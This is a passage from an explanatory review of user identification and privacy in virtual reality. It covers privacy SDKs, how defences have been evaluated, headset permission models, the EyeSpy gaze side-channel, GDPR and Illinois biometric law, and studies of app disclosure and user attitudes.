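Ibragimov and colleagues built their mechanisms into the XR Privacy SDK, a software kit for Unity programs. In a panel in the virtual scene, the user chooses between casual and competitive use and moves a slider from "Least Privacy, Most Usable" to "Most Privacy, Least Usable". By default, the "Most Privacy" end gives the strongest protection that stays within the usability limits. Users could easily misread that label, because at comparable settings the attack still identified about a quarter of the people.

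The researchers added the kit to several of Unity's sample games, each in less than 15 minutes and with about six lines of code. The frame rate fell from 37.61 to 37.45 frames a second because the kit added about a tenth of a millisecond of computing time to each frame. That figure doesn't include the lag that smoothing adds to the movement.

The kit can protect users from other players and from servers that receive the altered data, but it protects them much less from the program's developer. The developer has to choose to install it, and because it runs inside the program, the program's other code could still read the original data. Protection against a dishonest developer would have to run in the headset's operating system, before the program receives any data.

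### How well other defences have been tested

The weaknesses of this study are common in the field, and in some respects it is better than most. The 2026 review by Ibragimov and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences, of which 42 aimed to prevent recognition:

| What the review counted | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested only against oblivious attackers | 26 |
| Tested only against adaptive attackers | 11 |
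| Tested against both | 5 |
| Protects the live stream | 27 |
| Protects stored collections | 20 |
| Acts physically, before the sensors record | 3 |
| Includes a user study, out of the 30 live and physical defences | 10 |
| Provides public data or code | 18 |

More than half the papers don't show whether an attacker who retrained a recogniser would defeat the defence. Results from tests with and without retraining can't be compared directly, so a mechanism that lowers identification to 10% in one paper may be weaker than one that lowers it to 30% in another.

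When several signals are available, the review suggests testing an adaptive attacker by giving it several signals and the oblivious attacker only one. This test could be too lenient, because in the paired study an attacker with unprotected gaze and protected body motion did worse with both signals than with gaze alone. An adaptive test should cover every combination of signals, retrain the attacker on altered data, and report the attacker's best result.

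The number of participants ranged from four to 56,082, with a median of 61. Even these counts can make a test look harder than it was. The review lists 445 participants for the paired study, apparently by adding the 407 artificial people in Chimera to the 38 in OpenNEEDS, but no gallery held more than 46.

Results are also hard to compare when gallery sizes differ, as with Deep Motion Masking. Nair and colleagues reported that at most 3.7% of 1,000 people remained identifiable, while the paired study reported 41.3% of 46 people for the same mechanism and game. These figures are 37 and 19 times the rate expected from guessing, so the two results conflict much less than they seem to. The two studies also used different attacks. The review recommends reporting results for several gallery sizes, such as 50, 100 and 150 people. It found only one paper that explicitly examined the effect of gallery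 size, the study of 9,202 people's gaze by Lohr and colleagues.

Physical defences, the only kind that works against the headset's maker, are the least studied. The University of Florida page lists one project that acts on the eye-tracking hardware, EyeVEIL. It aims to prevent iris recognition, but users can still be identified by how their eyes move.

### Asking users instead of measuring centimetres

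The paired study did not test its methods on users, so its claim that the best pairs remain usable depends entirely on the limits of two degrees, 21 centimetres and 80% of the score. The study of 286 people by Ibragimov and Ragan, described earlier, measured how well displacement predicts what people will accept.

Each participant rated five recordings altered by the same method, with average displacements of up to 11 centimetres. Displacement explained 0.8% of the variation in a participant's willingness from one recording to the next. The participant's ratings of the motion, the privacy risk and their trust in the protection together explained 37.5%, and adding displacement raised this to 38.1%. Trust had the strongest link with willingness.

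The contrast is partly due to the method. People answered similar questions about trust and willingness, on the same form and about the same clip. One asked whether they would feel confident relying on the system, and another whether they would like to use it. Someone who agrees with the first is likely to agree with the second, whatever the recording looks like. The low figure for displacement doesn't have this problem and is the more useful finding. It suggests that a limit in centimetres is a poor guide to what users will accept, at least up to 11 centimetres.

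The paired study allows almost twice that displacement, and participants in this experiment saw nothing comparable. They also didn't see Deep Motion Masking or two mechanisms applied in sequence. They judged recordings of a stranger and didn't have to play, talk or pick anything up while a mechanism altered their own movements.

Participants with more VR experience were also less willing to use the protection than novices, particularly at large displacements. Those who had used privacy mechanisms before were more willing than those who hadn't. The participants came from university computer science courses, their median age was 20, and only 24% had any experience with such mechanisms. A mechanism that satisfies this group might still annoy the regular players who have the most recordings online.

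Ibragimov and Ragan suggest that a leaderboard could show players several protected versions of a recording and let them choose which to publish. This would respect players' preferences about how they look, but it wouldn't help them identify the safest version. They can see whether a movement looks jerky but not whether a neural network would still recognise them, so their trust in a mechanism isn't evidence that it works.

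## Platform permissions and biometric law

The headset's operating system controls what data each program receives. Apple, Meta and Google have set different rules:

| Signal | Apple Vision Pro | Meta Quest | Android XR (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Withheld from ordinary apps | With permission, on models that track the eyes | With permission, at coarse or fine precision |
| Head position and rotation | Available to apps that take over the whole view | Available, with no permission listed | With permission, except for some programs |
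| Hands | With permission | Available through controllers, with no permission listed | With permission |

According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), Vision Pro doesn't share eye input with apps, websites or Apple itself. An app must ask permission to read the hands, and then receives their approximate size and shape as well as their movements. Head data are easier to get. Once an app has taken over the whole view, it can read the headset's position and orientation, as Apple's *DeviceAnchor* describes. Apple requires permission for some of the data available to such apps, but its reference page for this feature, *WorldTrackingProvider*, mentions authorisation only for tracking anchors, which are fixed points in the surroundings.

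Meta's *Getting started with Movement SDK*, updated in October 2026, lists separate permissions for body, face and eye tracking. Face tracking also needs the microphone permission, because the software uses sound as well as sensor data. The list has no permission for the positions of the headset and controllers, which a program could hardly work without. Meta's *Eye Tracking for Movement SDK for Unity* adds that only the Quest Pro and Meta VR Glasses can track the eyes. Programs on a Quest 3 or 3S therefore can't collect gaze data, but they can still read the user's head and hand movements.

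Google's rules look stricter, since *ManifestPermission* classifies eye, face, hand and even head tracking as "dangerous", which means a program must ask the user for permission while it is running. However, a program that uses OpenXR, an open standard for XR software, receives head data without asking if it starts in a full-view mode that Google calls "unmanaged".

Refusing permission for body tracking may give users very little protection. Google's *Build with supported OpenXR extensions* explains that Android XR estimates the body's position from the head and hands. A program that already has the head and hand data could make a similar estimate without that permission. This doesn't apply to tracking suits or external cameras, which measure the legs and trunk directly.

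Apps on Meta's headsets and Magic Leap's augmented reality glasses must request permission to use the microphone. Magic Leap also requires apps to request permission for eye tracking, but it classifies hand tracking as a "normal" permission, which Android grants without asking the user.

A permission controls whether a program receives a signal, but not what the program does with it. A program that has the microphone for voice chat can also use the audio to recognise the speaker. Denying a permission doesn't always protect the user either, because a headset's motion sensors can pick up traces of speech, and another user can identify someone from video of their avatar.

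### Meta's contract with developers

Meta's *Developer Data Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, also restricts what developers may do with headset position, gaze, microphone data and measurements of the hands, body and face. Developers may not use these data to identify anyone, and the policy gives gait recognition as an example. They also may not re-identify users or, with a few exceptions, combine the data with data from other sources. These rules would forbid a developer from matching players against recordings from a public leaderboard, even without learning anyone's legal name.

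Meta can remove the programs and account of a developer who breaks its rules, and it promises to review programs at least once a year. But a developer can run a recogniser on its own servers, where a review of the program wouldn't reveal it. Meta also reserves the right to inspect developers' computer systems and records. That clause refers to "Meta Horizon User Data", which Meta defines separately from data obtained directly from a headset, so it is unclear whether the clause lets Meta check how a developer has handled motion or gaze data.

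Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) states that Meta deletes images of the eyes after processing them on the headset and never shares them with apps. Once a user lets another company's app receive gaze directions, however, Meta doesn't control how that company uses, stores or shares them. The notice advises users to give access only to apps they trust. Gaze data can also reach Meta in crash reports.

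### Withholding gaze and passing on the selection

On Vision Pro, a person selects a button by looking at it and pinching two fingers together. The operating system works out which button the person was looking at and, according to UploadVR, sends the app only the selection, not what else the person looked at before pinching.

Withholding the gaze stream from an app protects against identification better than adding noise or smoothing. The gaze recognisers described earlier need eye positions or features computed from them, and an attacker can't restore data the app never received. The app still receives the person's selections and their timing, which may reveal the person's interests.

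Withholding gaze data also rules out some legitimate uses. An app can't make an avatar's eyes follow the user's real eyes, and a game can't use gaze alone as a control, the way the shooting game in the study by Wilson and colleagues did. Researchers and advertisers can't measure what people look at. Cognitive3D's *Tracking the headset position and gaze* describes recording the direction the headset faces as a substitute. That direction is a poor guide to small eye movements, but recording it gives the analytics company head-motion data, which can also identify people.

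Foveated rendering, which draws the most detail where the user is looking, is another difficulty. In *visionOS VR mode / eye tracking / dynamic foveated rendering*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks for gaze data to do this in other companies' graphics software. The answer is that apps can't have the data but can use Apple's own graphics software, which adjusts the detail for them.

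Apple has since made an exception for programs that stream pictures to the headset from another computer. In 2026 WhisperTheWolf asked Apple, in *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, to let trusted developers use gaze data for this purpose. An Apple engineer replied that version 27 of the operating system would give approximate eye data to streaming extensions that Apple had reviewed. The extension runs separately from the game, the user must agree at the start of every session, and Apple has added technical restrictions to help keep the data inside the extension.

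Another developer, in *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR using KRVR's native PCVR streaming app*, asked for summaries such as the ratio of fixations to saccades, hoping these would protect privacy. An Apple engineer answered that eye data were available only to the streaming protocol. Caution is reasonable because Zhang and colleagues could identify some people from broadly similar summary statistics.

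### EyeSpy: inferring gaze from the graphics workload

A headset that withholds gaze data from programs may still use it internally for foveated rendering, in which the graphics processor works harder on objects near the centre of the user's gaze. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can reveal where the user is looking. Programs can measure how long each frame takes to draw, as developers routinely do to diagnose slow games. A malicious program can arrange its graphics so that these times depend on the gaze direction, then infer the direction from them.

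Fifteen people explored a virtual street in a Quest Pro. The attack inferred their gaze with average errors of 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 degrees vertically, or about 15 and 10 centimetres on a surface two metres away. On another headset, the Varjo XR-4, the average errors were 4.0 and 3.2 degrees. In a desktop simulation with higher frame rates, the errors fell to about one degree. The Quest Pro users reported no significant difference in picture quality between sessions with and without the attack.

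The attack produced about one gaze position a second on the Quest Pro. This is enough to tell which advertisement or avatar holds someone's attention, but too slow to measure the speed of a saccade. The gaze recognisers described earlier used dozens or hundreds of samples a second. Maynard and colleagues suggest that software could fill in the missing movement well enough to identify people, but they didn't test this. EyeSpy is therefore good evidence that a program can get round a gaze permission, but much weaker evidence that it can identify users this way.

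The researchers consider Vision Pro a clear example of the devices at risk, because it withholds gaze data from apps but lets them measure their own performance. They didn't test the attack on it. On the Quest Pro, reducing the strength of foveated rendering to a tenth of the default raised the attack's horizontal error from 2.8 to 9.3 degrees for one participant, but it also loses some of the saving in graphics work. The researchers also built a detector that recognised their attack almost perfectly from a second of performance data, but they warn that an attacker who varied the method might evade it.

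### The GDPR: behaviour counts, but so does the purpose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to data about an identified or identifiable person. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that gaze and gait data can qualify. Organisations that handle such data must then be open about doing so, treat people fairly, and limit what they collect and how long they keep it. Replacing a name with a pseudonym may not remove these duties if the person's movements still make them identifiable.

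The GDPR defines biometric data as data that result from specific technical processing, concern characteristics such as a person's body or behaviour, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Its strictest rules apply when an organisation processes such data in order to identify someone uniquely. The organisation may do so only under one of a limited set of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent.

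Every signal a headset records concerns the body or behaviour, so whether it counts as biometric data depends on the other conditions. A program that uses gaze directions only to move an avatar's eyes is probably not processing biometric data, but one that turns them into an embedding and searches a gallery for the person they came from almost certainly is. The same distinction applies to voice recordings and skeletons. Meta states that it doesn't use eye tracking to identify people. If that is true, its own use would fall outside the strictest rules, but the ordinary duties would still apply.

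The definition sets no minimum accuracy for "unique identification". The system that identified the Beat Saber players surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether the Würzburg method does, because it was usually wrong when it matched people between programs. A better recogniser may also later identify people in recordings that seemed safe when a company collected them, so the answer could change even if the stored data stays the same.

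### Illinois: a list without behaviour

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) relies on a list of identifiers. It includes scans of the retina or iris, scans of hand or face geometry, and voiceprints. The table compares the two laws on a plain reading of their definitions:

| Signal | Characteristics relevant to the GDPR | Position under the Illinois list |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Eye behaviour | Not listed |
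| Head and hand motion | Movement habits, height and arm length | Motion not listed, but a scan of hand shape is |
| Full-body skeleton | Gait and limb lengths | Not listed |
| Voice | Vocal tract and speaking habits | Voiceprints listed |

FPF notes that BIPA doesn't explicitly cover behavioural characteristics or eye tracking, and may not apply to such data at all. Eye-tracking cameras photograph the eye, so BIPA could apply to a company that used the images to scan the iris. But a program that receives only gaze directions has no image to scan.

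An app on Vision Pro that has permission to track the user's hands obtains their approximate size and shape, which could amount to a scan of hand geometry. The position of a controller probably could not. Measurements of facial expressions might also count as face geometry if they describe the shape of the face. An ordinary voice recording isn't necessarily a voiceprint, but an embedding made to recognise the speaker is very close to what the word usually means.

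Illinois law therefore protects voice most clearly and gives very little protection to head and hand motion. Protection may differ in other states. Meta's developer policy also requires compliance with privacy acts in California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut. If a state's definition of biometric data included behaviour, its law could protect motion and gaze as well.

### What programs disclose

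Legal duties and store rules help users only if developers follow them. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem*, examined 6,565 apps from the Oculus, Pico, Viveport, Microsoft and PlayStation stores. A third of the apps did not declare their use of sensitive data, and 21.5% had no valid privacy policy. Of the policies that did exist, 34% contained nothing specific to VR.

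The researchers then searched the code of 802 free programs from the Oculus and Pico stores for instructions that read eye movements, hand gestures, body motion or other VR-specific data. Almost a fifth of the programs accessed such data without disclosing it correctly in their privacy policies.

Because this kind of analysis doesn't involve running the code, it can't show whether a program sent the data to anyone or tried to identify users. Some developers may have copied a general policy or included a software development kit without checking what it collected. Paid programs might differ from the free ones. Even so, users who read the privacy policies before installing these programs would often have been misinformed.

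### What users object to

*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about augmented reality with eye tracking. Participants read short scenarios in which an app inferred one of 11 things about them from their eye movements. The scenarios varied in how the app used the information, who received it and how long they kept it.

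People were less comfortable with an app inferring their identity or sexual preference than with it inferring their alertness or stress. They minded less when the use benefited them, and more when other people could see the data. Germans were more concerned overall than Americans. Whether the device was a pair of glasses or a smartphone made no clear difference, and how long the data were kept had no consistent effect.

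The participants were reacting to imagined situations, and people often accept more in practice than they say they would. They also knew what the app would infer, which users may not learn from a permission request. An Apple developer tutorial gives an example of the explanation users see when an app asks to track a hand-held controller: "Tracking accessory movements to carve into virtual clay". Users who read this learn why the app needs the data, but not that the same movements could identify them.
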